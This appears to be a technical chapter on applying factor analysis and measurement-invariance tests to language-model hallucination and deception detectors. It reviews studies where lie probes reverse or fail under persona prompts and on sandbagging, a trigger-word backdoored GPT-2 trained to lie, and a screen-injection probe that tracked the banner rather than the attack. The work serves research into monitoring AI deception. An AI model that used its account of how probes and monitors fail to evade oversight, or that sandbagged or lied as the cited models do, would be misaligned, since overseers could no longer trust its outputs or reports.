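After collecting the scores, the analyst first tests for configural invariance, which means that every condition has the same factors (latent variables inferred from correlated scores), reflected by the same detectors. For hallucination and deception detectors, the main question is whether there is one factor or two. A perplexity score and a lie probe might both reflect how suspect a response is overall, or the perplexity score might reflect the model's uncertainty and the lie probe its dishonesty. If one factor is enough to explain the scores under prompt A but two are needed under prompt B, the conditions have no common scale, and there is no point in comparing loadings or intercepts.

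### Fitting one factor and two

In a hypothetical example, three hallucination detectors and three deception detectors score responses under prompts A and B. The analyst first computes the correlations among the six detectors separately for each prompt.

The one-factor model predicts these correlations from the loadings. If η and all the scores have variance 1, the correlation between detectors i and j is

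r = λᵢλⱼ.

The two-factor model gives the hallucination detectors one latent variable and the deception detectors another. The formula still holds for two detectors of the same kind, but for one of each kind it becomes

r = λᵢλⱼφ,

where φ is the correlation between the factors. With every loading at 0.8 and φ at 0.3, detectors of the same kind correlate at 0.64 and detectors of different kinds at 0.19. No single set of loadings can reproduce both numbers, so the one-factor model fits badly. If φ is close to 1, the two models predict nearly the same correlations and the simpler one will do.

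Six detectors give 21 variances and covariances. The one-factor model has 12 free parameters and the two-factor model has 13, so either can fail to fit the data. Analysts usually judge fit with two indices. The CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the detectors are uncorrelated, and the RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom. By the conventional cutoffs, a CFI of at least 0.90 is acceptable and at least 0.95 is good, while the RMSEA should be at most 0.08 and preferably at most 0.06. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applies these cutoffs to simulated questionnaire data. Psychometricians set them for questionnaires, so they are only a rough guide for detectors.

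If the same model fits under both prompts, the analyst compares the loadings, often using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of loadings are proportional. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats factors as equivalent at 0.95 or above. However, the coefficient can stay high when one loading falls sharply. Loadings of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 under prompt A and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 under prompt B have a congruence of 0.93, although the third detector barely reflects the factor under prompt B. It also helps to read the individual loadings and check whether any detector has moved from one factor to the other, which would be a clear configural failure.

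The choice of detectors can also create a second factor. If all the hallucination detectors are uncertainty scores and all the deception detectors are probes, the two factors may only reflect the difference between uncertainty scores and probes. Each group should therefore include both probes and other kinds of detector. The analyst could add a probe like the one Obeso and colleagues built to the hallucination group. The deception group could include a score based on the model's own report of whether it was truthful. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), such a score had a median AUROC of 91.3% across eight models trained to deceive, compared with 90.8% for a probe.

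### What an AUROC leaves open

An AUROC relates one detector to one label, so it doesn't provide the correlations required for a configural test. A probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still track something other than the intended concept.

*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe for an AI agent that operates a computer. The probe separated ordinary screens from screens overlaid with a malicious instruction, with an AUROC of 0.998. But it could separate ordinary screens from screens with a scrambled, meaningless banner in the same place equally well, and it could not reliably distinguish the malicious banner from the scrambled one. The original AUROC therefore did not show that the probe was detecting malicious content.

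A detector whose scores reverse between prompts can still pass the configural test, strictly read. Configural invariance requires the same loadings to be fixed at zero in each condition, but it doesn't constrain the values of the loadings the analyst estimates. A probe that loads +0.8 on a factor under prompt A and −0.8 on the same factor under prompt B therefore passes. It fails the metric test, which requires equal loadings. The reversal is serious in practice because a high score under prompt B indicates an honest response rather than a deceptive one.

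*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* reports what looks like such a reversal. Probes trained on role-playing scenarios had AUROCs below 0.5 on all five models when applied to sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Multiplying the probe scores by −1 raised the AUROCs to about 0.73–0.84, but a user would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know that the sign needs changing.

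Analysts also have to set the sign of the factor, because flipping the sign of η and of every loading leaves the fit unchanged. They do this by choosing one detector and making its loading positive in every condition. If that detector is the one that reversed, the other five will appear to have reversed instead.

### Crossing truth with belief

The number of factors depends on both the detectors and the responses in the data. If the data contain only honest correct answers and lies that are false, falsity and dishonesty always occur together, so detectors of either one separate the same two groups. This pushes φ towards 1, and a single factor may fit well even if the detectors would disagree on other data. According to *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception.

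To separate the two constructs, the analyst needs true and false statements that the model believes, and true and false statements that it disbelieves:

| | Model believes the statement | Model disbelieves the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is true | Honest correct answer | Lie that happens to be true |
| Statement is false | Hallucination | Ordinary lie |

With equal numbers in the four cells, falsity and dishonesty are uncorrelated by construction.

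Lies that happen to be true are hard to find, but an analyst can produce them with yes/no questions (this design does not come from a published study). Some of the questions should be ones that the model consistently gets wrong as a helpful assistant, such as questions about common misconceptions. If the analyst tells it to lie on these, it gives the true answer. The other questions should be ones it consistently gets right, so that its lies are false.

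The analysis compares each lie with the honest answer to the same question, which cancels out any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. If a probe's score rises by 4 points when the model lies on either set, the probe tracks dishonesty. If the score rises by 4 on the questions the model knows and falls by 4 on the misconceptions, it tracks falsity. The instruction to lie is still a confounder, so the lies should come from several kinds of prompt, including some that give the model a reason to lie without telling it to.

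*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) covers the case in the bottom row of the table. Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small early language model, to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and wrongly if it did. He trained another copy only on the wrong answers. The two models gave the same false answers, but only the first, the lying model, had learned the true ones. The share of the structure in the activations that lay outside their eight strongest directions was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the lying model. Falsity can't explain this difference, since both models' answers were equally false. The trigger word could explain some of it, however, because only the lying model's prompts contained it.

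### Fifteen personas and a shared prompt

The most detailed evidence that probes can change what they track comes from von Klinski and colleagues. In their dataset of 8,916 responses, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answer 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the helpful assistant and once as one of 15 "anti-factual" personas. Five personas are from the real world (such as an astrologer), five are fictional (such as a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*) and five are historical (such as an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe). The system prompt could describe the persona but not tell the model how to answer. A language model checked that each pair of answers disagreed, and the first author then reviewed the pairs by hand.

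The team moved both answers to after the persona prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which one was false. The "Did you lie?" probe and the probe trained on honesty instructions then fell below chance, while the probe trained on paired replies performed about as well as before.

Half of the answers in the shared arrangement came from a different prompt, and this mismatch alone could have lowered the probes' scores. As a control, the team placed both answers after the assistant prompt, which also leaves half of them mismatched. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the honesty-instruction probe scored 0.819, so the mismatch can't explain why their scores dropped under the persona.

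Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the detector might be tracking three other properties of the responses. For each property, they built a test in which it accompanied false answers instead of true ones.

The likelihood test checks whether a probe is just tracking the probability the model assigns to a response. Such a probe could do well on the original data, where the model assigned the honest answer a higher probability in 83.1% of pairs. In the test, a long run of earlier questions rewards wrong answers with points, until the model assigns the wrong answer a higher probability every time.

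In the persona-belief test, the model plays a character with a private false belief, such as Nora, who thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her, so if it answers truthfully, it contradicts her belief but doesn't disobey an instruction.

The compliance test is the one with the formatting instruction, which only the wrong answer follows.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B are AUROCs for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones:

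| Probe | Own prompt | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Paired replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Counterbalanced training | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All three existing probes fail the compliance test, and the honesty-instruction probe also fails the likelihood test. But obedience to a formatting rule doesn't explain which probes fail under the personas, because the paired-reply probe did worst on the compliance test but best of the three with the shared persona prompt. The model may represent obeying a format and staying in character differently, or other properties may be involved.

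### Repairing the probe

The last row of the table shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained on counterbalanced examples. They combined true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, including negated statements, with yes/no questions whose system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. For example, "No matter the question, always answer with No" comes before a question whose answer is yes. They included both answers to each question, each labelled as correct or incorrect. The obedient answer to these questions is false, and the model also assigns it a much higher probability. A probe that relied on obedience or probability would misclassify the answers, so the regression has to use another feature.

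The perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are unsurprising, since the team designed the training data to remove those confounders. The score of 0.976 under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas.

The added questions account for nearly all of the probe's resistance to compliance, but most of its improvement on personas came from reading a different token. An older probe trained on the same kind of factual statements scored 0.607 under the shared persona prompt. Reading the token that ends the model's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised this to 0.898. Putting the statements into a chat format changed little (0.885), and adding the counterbalancing questions, which have forced wrong answers, brought it to 0.975. On the compliance test, the score stayed below 0.17 until the team added those questions,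 and then rose to 1.000.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had AUROCs of 1.000, 1.000 and 0.990 on the three tests. It scored 1.000 when each answer followed its own prompt, but 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. None of the three tested properties explains such a strong reversal, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they have probably missed other confounders. Perhaps the model answers the follow-up question in character. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round has lied by that persona's standards. The test with Nora might miss this because it presents her belief as private and doesn't require the model to speak for her. The counterbalanced probe, which asks no follow-up question, scored 0.988 on the same responses.

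These AUROCs suggest that several probes track a different concept under the persona prompt, but they are not a factor analysis, because the paper scores each probe against the label separately and doesn't report how the probes' scores correlate. Even with those correlations, the persona data could not distinguish a probe that tracks obedience from one that tracks falsity with the sign reversed. In the shared arrangement, every false answer stays in character and every true one breaks character, so the two probes would rank the answers identically. The data also could not separate falsity from dishonesty, because the team discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. The responses are public, though, so a researcher could run all the probes on them, add uncertainty scores and honest mistakes, and fit the one-factor and two-factor models under each prompt.

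### Controls that use only text or format

Detectors can also agree because they all respond to the wording. They would then form a clean factor with the same loadings in every condition and pass the configural test.

Results on hallucination benchmarks suggest that a detector may not track the same concept in each condition. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which put a correct and a hallucinated answer into the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a score that only compared the words of the answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. The paper's own probe reached 0.96 on HaluEval, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses.

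Free-form responses don't remove the problem entirely. On HaluBench, a free-form benchmark, the same probe reached 0.915, but the text-only score was still 0.77. On RAGTruth, where models answer from supplied documents, the probe was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) attribute the better results others reported on RAGTruth largely to a spurious correlation in the data (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*).

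The most direct control is to compare replies with identical wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) did this with a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some denials are lies, because the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, classifying replies only by whether they denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 across the whole dataset. The test was then restricted to replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these, three directions built by contrasting dishonest with honest role-play had AUROCs between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the best random directions (0.733).

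Al Zami and colleagues got a better result with a different direction, which they built by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denials. It scored 0.793 on the identical replies. Of three other models, one gave a clearly positive result, one a barely positive result and one a negative result, the last based on only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials also answered different questions, so the direction may partly track subject matter.

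Format can mislead a probe even when the content is the same. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format. It classified none of the casually written test prompts as tests. Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the same counterbalancing that repaired the lie probe, and the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This second probe was tested on items from the same four sources as its training items, so the low error rate may not carry over to new sources.

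Uncertainty scores also depend on format. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of deciding whether a model knows an answer. Shuffling the answer options doesn't change a question's meaning, but in some cases it cut the overlap between a method's verdicts before and after shuffling to about 40%. Results also differed between methods, and on one dataset two methods gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions.

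That 7% is little evidence for or against a common factor because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the methods reject very different shares of the questions. If one method rejects nearly every question and another rejects almost none, their verdicts will rarely match, even if both rank the questions in the same order. The analyst should therefore fit the factor models to the raw scores, not the verdicts.

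Differences in language raise the same issue as differences in format. *CrossHallu* (2026) found that the entropies of hallucinated and correct responses overlapped substantially for most models on Arabic questions. It suggests that high entropy in Arabic may partly reflect the language's variability and complex word forms. If so, an entropy score that tracks the model's uncertainty in English could track that uncertainty much less closely in Arabic.

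Adding a text-only score as a seventh detector is a simple way to include such controls in the configural test. If the score loads on the hallucination factor about as strongly as the probes do, the factor may reflect only wording.

### Do hallucination and deception detectors share a factor?

No published factor analysis appears to answer this question, so the evidence is indirect. The most relevant test is in Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), which examined whether deception probes on Gemma 3 models merely track entropy. The correlation between probe scores and entropy was at most 0.454 in size, so the two share at most about a fifth of their variance. Removing the part of the scores that entropy could predict changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is evidence against probe scores and entropy reflecting either a single factor or two unrelated ones.

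Other results suggest some overlap. The honesty-instruction probe failed the likelihood test on Llama, which suggests it tracks probability to some extent. On the smallest chat model Nyoma tested, his measure was higher for hallucinations than for honest answers, so it may partly reflect uncertainty there. But on another model, Phi-3-mini, it separated lies from hallucinations perfectly.

Hallucination detectors may not form a single factor. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes semantic illusions and confabulations from responses in which the model expresses uncertainty, and doesn't count the last as hallucinations. Existing methods detected expressed uncertainty best. Methods based on the model's words did worst on confabulations, which contain no verbal sign of doubt, while methods based on its internal states did better on confabulations than on semantic illusions.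 A measure of stated doubt and a hallucination probe could therefore separate into two factors even if the data contained no lies.

Some deception probes transfer well between kinds of falsehood. The probes in *Telling FIBS* were trained only on false statements about the model's context, yet detected false statements about the model itself with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth largely worked on one another's statements. The same probes did little better than chance when the model lied to agree with a user, or when the prompt told it to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. But a single probe trained on all of these cases did well on each. A probe's failure to transfer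 therefore doesn't prove that no shared direction exists, since its training data may not have been varied enough to find it.

Several studies have instead counted the directions that carry information about deception, and found many. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. They found between 20 and almost 100 such directions, depending on the model. In Kumar's experiments, a single direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) needed 8 to 15 components of the activations for a probe trained on role-play to generalize to other kinds of deception.

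However, the number of directions is not the number of factors. Ying and colleagues show why with a measure of similarity between two probes with weights w₁ and w₂:

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the whole expression is the correlation between the scores. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine between the directions explained 56%. Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still produce highly correlated scores, if the activations vary together along both directions. The cosine of 0.37 that Noël measured between probes from different prompts doesn't show that they belong to different factors, and neither do Boxo and colleagues' hundred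 directions.

The failures on particular kinds of lie are better evidence for more than one deception factor, because they concern scores. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, choosing the best single probe raised the average AUROC by 0.032 over a standard probe, and choosing the best probe for each kind of deception raised it by 0.108. Some of the larger gain may come from choosing those probes after seeing the results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) attributes part of the apparent gap between lying and agreeing with a user's mistake to differences in prompt format. With identical formats, the two relied on many of the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), but the directions in the most important heads matched only partly, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81.

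A reasonable starting hypothesis is therefore two moderately correlated factors, one for uncertainty and one for deception. Lies told to please a user are the most likely to need a third factor.

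## Testing equal loadings and equal intercepts

Once the same factor structure fits in every condition, the analyst can test whether the loadings and intercepts are also equal. The usual tool is multi-group factor analysis, which fits the measurement model s = τ + λη + ε to all conditions at once and can constrain chosen parameters to be equal across them. If the fit gets much worse when the loadings λ are constrained, metric invariance has failed. If it gets much worse only when the intercepts τ are constrained as well, scalar invariance has failed.

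The simplest useful case has four detectors, one latent variable η and two prompts, A and B. If the configural test supported two factors, each factor needs its own detectors, but the steps are the same.

### Setting the scale

The latent variable η has no natural unit. Doubling η and halving every loading leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the analyst has to fix a unit before estimating the model. Three common ways to do this are setting one detector's loading to 1, making the loadings average 1, and setting the variance of η to 1 in one condition.

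Klopp and Klößner (2023), in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*, proved that the choice of scale doesn't affect the fit when all the loadings are constrained to be equal. Their result addresses a warning in some textbooks that the first method might hide a difference in the chosen detector's loading by setting it to 1 in both conditions. They also simulated two groups of 300 respondents answering six items, two of which had different loadings in the two groups. They fitted the equal-loadings model to ten such samples using eight choices of scale, and within each sample the misfit was the same for all eight.

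Their rule is to fix the scale in one group only, because equal loadings give the other group the same scale. Here, the analyst sets η's mean to 0 and variance to 1 under prompt A, and estimates each under prompt B as soon as the constraints allow.

The simulation also shows how a false constraint distorts other estimates. The true variance of η was twice as large in the second group as in the first, but in the first simulated sample the equal-loadings model estimated it as 3.3 times as large. Two items had larger loadings in the second group, which spread out their scores. With the loadings held equal, this extra spread inflated the estimated variance of η in that group.

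Klopp and Klößner also show that a single loading can't be tested by itself. If the analyst constrains only the probe's loading, the estimated variance of η under prompt B can adjust to satisfy the constraint without worsening the fit. With two constrained loadings, the test can detect a change in their ratio. If every loading halves under prompt B, the metric test passes and the estimated variance of η falls instead.

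### Counting the degrees of freedom

Four detectors give four variances, six covariances and four means in each condition, so two conditions give 28 numbers. The degrees of freedom are 28 minus the number of parameters the model estimates.

| Model | Loadings | Residual variances | Intercepts | Estimated for η under prompt B | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 8 | 8 | 8 | nothing | 24 | 4 |
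| Metric | 4 | 8 | 8 | variance | 21 | 7 |
| Scalar | 4 | 8 | 4 | variance and mean | 18 | 10 |

Making the loadings equal removes four parameters. It also gives the two conditions a shared unit, so the model can estimate the variance of η under prompt B, which adds one parameter back. The net gain is three degrees of freedom. Klopp and Klößner give the general formula for this gain as (G − 1)(p − m), with G conditions, p detectors and m latent variables. Making the intercepts equal also removes four parameters and adds one, the mean of η under prompt B, for a gain of another three degrees of freedom.

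An easy mistake is to leave the variance of η fixed at 1 in both conditions, which gives the metric model 8 degrees of freedom instead of 7. The test will then also fail just because the responses vary more under one prompt, which invariance allows. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* recalculated the degrees of freedom for 302 invariance tests in 128 published studies. About a quarter of the studies had at least one discrepancy, and discrepancies were more common in the metric and scalar models.

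The configural model also has to fit well on its own, since the later steps only test whether the fit gets worse. In *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, Hayduk (2016) argues that researchers have routinely neglected to test this model properly, leaving many deficient studies.

### A constructed drop in scores

Suppose four detectors have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 under both prompts. Under prompt B, the responses really are less suspect, and the mean of η falls by 0.5. Prompt B also lowers the probe's intercept by 0.6, for a reason unrelated to η.

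| Detector | Loading | Change due to η | Change due to intercept | Total change | Total change divided by loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| Perplexity | 0.7 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Stated doubt | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.150 | −0.525 | |

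A researcher who averages the four detectors sees the score fall by 0.525. Of this, 0.150, or 29%, comes from the change in measurement.

The last column divides the change in each detector's mean by that detector's loading. If only η had changed, each mean would have moved in proportion to its loading, and every row would have the same number. The scalar test detects the discrepancy between the three detectors, which imply that η fell by 0.5, and the probe, which implies that it fell by 1.25.

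The scalar model allows only one value for the change in the mean of η. If η and each detector's scores have a variance of 1 under both prompts, the model estimates a fall of about 0.68, because it weights the detectors by how precisely they reflect η. This estimate overstates the real change by more than a third, and the model fits the means of all four detectors badly.

### How much worse is too much?

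The software finds the parameter values that bring the predicted means and covariances closest to the observed ones. The model's chi-square is the remaining misfit, scaled up by the sample size. If the added constraints are true and give the model three more degrees of freedom, the chi-square should rise by about 3 on average, and by more than 7.8 only 5% of the time. In the constructed example, with 200 responses per prompt, it rises by about 75, so scalar invariance clearly fails.

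The result of this test depends heavily on sample size. Suppose the probe's intercept had shifted by only 0.05 standard deviations. The expected rise in chi-square would be 3.5 with 200 responses per prompt, barely more than expected by chance, and about 30 with 10,000. Language models can easily produce 10,000 responses, so a detector study could reject invariance over differences too small to matter. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes the test as often too restrictive.

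Most researchers therefore also look at the CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

where χ²₀ and df₀ belong to the baseline model with uncorrelated detectors. By convention, invariance fails if the CFI drops by more than about 0.01 from one step to the next. Sample size multiplies the expected misfit in both the numerator and the denominator, so it largely cancels. In the example, the shift of 0.05 lowers the CFI by about 0.0008 whether there are 200 responses or 10,000, and the shift of 0.6 lowers it by about 0.11.

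Small samples are still a problem for the CFI. With 50 responses per prompt, its denominator is only about 165, so random variation of less than 2 points in the chi-square can move the CFI by 0.01. The 0.01 limit can also be too lenient. With the loadings used here, the probe's intercept has to shift by about 0.18 standard deviations before the CFI falls by that much, and a smaller shift may affect a monitor with a fixed threshold. It makes sense to report the estimated shift, with a confidence interval, alongside both criteria.

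The choice of criterion seems to affect what researchers conclude. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, reviewed published tests and found higher levels of invariance when researchers reported indices such as the CFI. These indices may be less strict than the chi-square, or researchers may prefer to report whichever criterion their data pass. Choosing the criterion before looking at the results would rule out the second possibility.

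### Skewed and bounded scores

The standard chi-square assumes normally distributed scores, and so does the CFI, which is computed from it. Detector scores are often far from normal. The entropy over ten sampled answers is zero whenever all the answers agree, and stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of its scale. Heavy tails usually inflate the chi-square, so the test rejects invariance too often. The effect on the CFI is harder to predict because the baseline model's chi-square changes too. A rescaled chi-square exists for such data, but the difference between two rescaled values doesn't follow the usual distribution, so it needs its own correction.

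Scores with a floor or ceiling cause a further problem because the measurement model is linear. Consider a hallucination probe whose output is the logistic function of its raw score. The slope of this function is 0.25 at a raw score of 0, but only 0.045 at a raw score of 3, where the output is already 0.95. If responses under prompt B contain many more hallucinations, most of their scores will lie on the flat part of the curve. The probe's loading will then seem to have dropped sharply, although its weights and its relation to η have not changed.

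Welzel and colleagues raised a general version of this objection in 2021 and defended it in *Against the Mainstream*. They argue that on scales with fixed end points, differences between group means produce non-invariance as an arithmetic artifact, so a failed invariance test doesn't show that the instrument works differently across groups.

For probes, an easy remedy is to use the raw score, w·h + b, which has no bounds. Entropy over ten samples, however, always lies between 0 and 3.32 bits, and no transformation can spread out the responses that score zero. An analyst can treat such scores as ordered categories and use a model designed for them. But Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) caution in *Does strict invariance matter?* that the usual rule, that equal loadings and intercepts justify comparing means, is only partly true for ordered categories.

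### The same questions under both prompts

Multi-group analysis treats the two conditions as separate samples, but in a paired design each question appears under both prompts. A question about an obscure chemist may raise perplexity under either prompt because the name is rare. This effect is unrelated to η, so it ends up in the residual, and the perplexity residuals under A and B will be correlated.

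Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire to the same people several times. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* tested people on four occasions and let each item's residuals correlate across occasions, following Mackinnon, Curtis and O'Connor's *A Tutorial in Longitudinal Measurement Invariance and Cross-lagged Panel Models Using Lavaan* (2022).

For detectors, each row of the data is now a question with eight scores, four under each prompt. The model has two latent variables, η under A and η under B, which are free to correlate, and four residual correlations, each between one detector's residuals under A and B. The eight scores have 36 variances and covariances and eight means, for a total of 44. The configural model estimates 29 parameters, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom. The metric model has 18 degrees of freedom and the scalar model has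 21, so each step still adds three.

Ignoring the pairing makes the intercept test too weak. If a detector's residuals correlate at 0.6 across prompts, residual noise adds only 40% as much variance to its mean difference as it would under the separate-samples model. The chi-square difference is then too small by the same factor, so the test misses real intercept shifts.

A study with ten wordings of each prompt has several scores per detector, question and condition. Averaging over the wordings brings the data back to eight columns. The standard errors then leave out the uncertainty that comes from using these ten wordings rather than others, so the analyst should also resample the wordings to see how much the estimated intercepts depend on them.

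### Partial invariance

When one intercept fails the equality test, the analyst can let it differ between conditions and keep the others equal. Leitgöb and colleagues trace this approach, called partial invariance, to a 1989 paper by Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén. Under this approach, two items with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough to compare latent means across groups.

In the constructed example, freeing the probe's intercept leaves the scalar model with 9 degrees of freedom. The model now recovers the true drops of 0.5 in η and 0.6 in the probe's intercept. The probe still helps estimate η for individual responses, but it no longer affects the estimated change in η's mean.

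Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* compared people's questionnaire answers with answers that GPT-4o-mini gave while impersonating people of the same demographic groups. Loadings were equal in all four of its studies, but intercepts were equal only for the two scales that the researchers had developed from simulated answers.

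The evidence on whether two invariant items are enough is mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues report that partial invariance was insufficient in a few studies but worked under a range of conditions in more recent simulations. Such simulations start from known parameters, so they can't show whether a particular data set meets those conditions.

With four detectors, the two-item rule can leave the result undetermined. Suppose the change divided by the loading were −0.5 for perplexity and disagreement but −1.25 for the probe and stated doubt. In one model, η fell by 0.5, and the probe and stated doubt have lower intercepts. In another, η fell by 1.25, and perplexity and disagreement have higher intercepts. Both models have 8 degrees of freedom and fit equally well. The analyst needs a reason from outside the scores to trust one pair, or at least a larger set of detectors, most of which agree.

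Even when all the intercepts are equal or corrected, the same score can correspond to different expected values of η in the two conditions. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that comparing individuals by their summed scores also requires equal latent means and equal omega coefficients. Omega is the share of a summed score's variance that comes from the latent variable, and it is 0.84 for the four detectors here. Because some of the score is noise, the best estimate of η lies between the value the score would imply without noise and the average η for the condition. With the probe's intercept corrected and all intercepts at zero, a response whose detectors average 0.75 has an expected η of 0.84 under prompt A and 0.76 under prompt B. This gap is small because omega is high, and it would be larger with noisier detectors.

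### A shift that all detectors share

The scalar test compares the detectors with one another, so it can't detect a change that affects all of them in the same way. For any constant c,

τ + λ(η + c) = (τ + λc) + λη.

The left side describes responses whose η has changed by c, and the right side describes unchanged responses with an intercept that has changed by λc. If every detector's intercept changes in this way, the two cases produce exactly the same scores. In the example, if η had stayed the same and the four intercepts had fallen by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.45, the scalar model would fit perfectly and give an estimated fall in η of 0.5.

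The test can miss intercept shifts even when they aren't exactly proportional to the loadings. If prompt B lowers every detector's score by 0.4 and leaves η unchanged, the shifts divided by the loadings range from −0.44 to −0.67. The CFI falls by 0.005, half the usual limit. With 200 responses in each of two separate samples, the expected rise in chi-square is 6.3, below the cutoff of 7.8. The analyst would probably accept scalar invariance and report that η fell by 0.49, even though the responses had not changed.

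This could easily happen with real detectors. A prompt that makes answers shorter or more formulaic could at the same time lower perplexity, disagreement among samples, and a probe's average score over tokens. Adding more detectors of the same kinds wouldn't help, since they would probably shift too.

The analyst therefore needs information about η that doesn't come from the detectors. If η is falsity, the prefilled design provides it. That design makes the mean of η equal across conditions, so any difference in means that the scalar model estimates is a shared shift in measurement. The analyst can subtract that shift from a later comparison of self-generated responses, assuming it is the same for prefilled and self-generated text.

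Truth labels for self-generated responses are another option. If η is falsity, correct answers should have about the same average η under prompts A and B, and so should incorrect answers. If both averages differ between prompts in the same direction, that suggests a shared shift. The labels must come from a source that works equally well under both prompts. A language model judge, for example, might be more lenient towards step-by-step answers, and this bias would look like a change in the detectors.

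If η is dishonesty, outside evidence is harder to find, because the text of an answer doesn't show whether the model believed it. The model's answers to the same question in other settings provide some evidence, but the belief may itself change with the prompt, as Smith and colleagues pointed out.

### Standardizing within each condition

Researchers often standardize scores before a factor analysis. If they do this separately for each prompt, every detector has a mean of 0 under both prompts, which removes the differences in means that the scalar test needs. In the constructed example, this erases the probe's fall of 1.00 and the smaller changes in the other detectors. The scalar model then fits the means perfectly with no change in η, so the analyst misses both the real change and the faulty intercept.

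Separate standardization can also make equal loadings look unequal. Suppose the loadings and residual variances are the same under both prompts, but the variance of η falls from 1 to 0.25 under prompt B. After standardization, the probe's loading falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and stated doubt's loading falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Their ratio falls from 0.89 to 0.77, so the metric test may reject equal loadings even though neither detector has changed.

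Converting scores to percentile ranks within each condition also makes the condition means equal. An analyst who wants comparable units should standardize the scores from both prompts using the mean and standard deviation from prompt A.

### Is invariance necessary at all?

Psychometricians disagree about whether a comparison needs any of these tests, though most think it does. In a 2022 reply to Welzel's group, Meuleman and colleagues defended invariance testing, arguing that comparisons between groups should reflect true differences and not differences in measurement. *Why Measurement Invariance Testing is Important in Comparative Values Research*, a European Values Study talk, also defends it, on the grounds that some of the criticisms rest on misconceptions about measurement and that the existing framework can accommodate others. Sühr and colleagues apply the majority view to language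 models.

Welzel and colleagues argue that bounded scales can produce non-invariance by themselves, which would make a failed invariance test inconclusive. This is a good reason to analyse raw probe scores, which are unbounded, and to be careful with entropy. But it doesn't justify ignoring a probe whose raw score changes between prompting conditions when the answers are identical.

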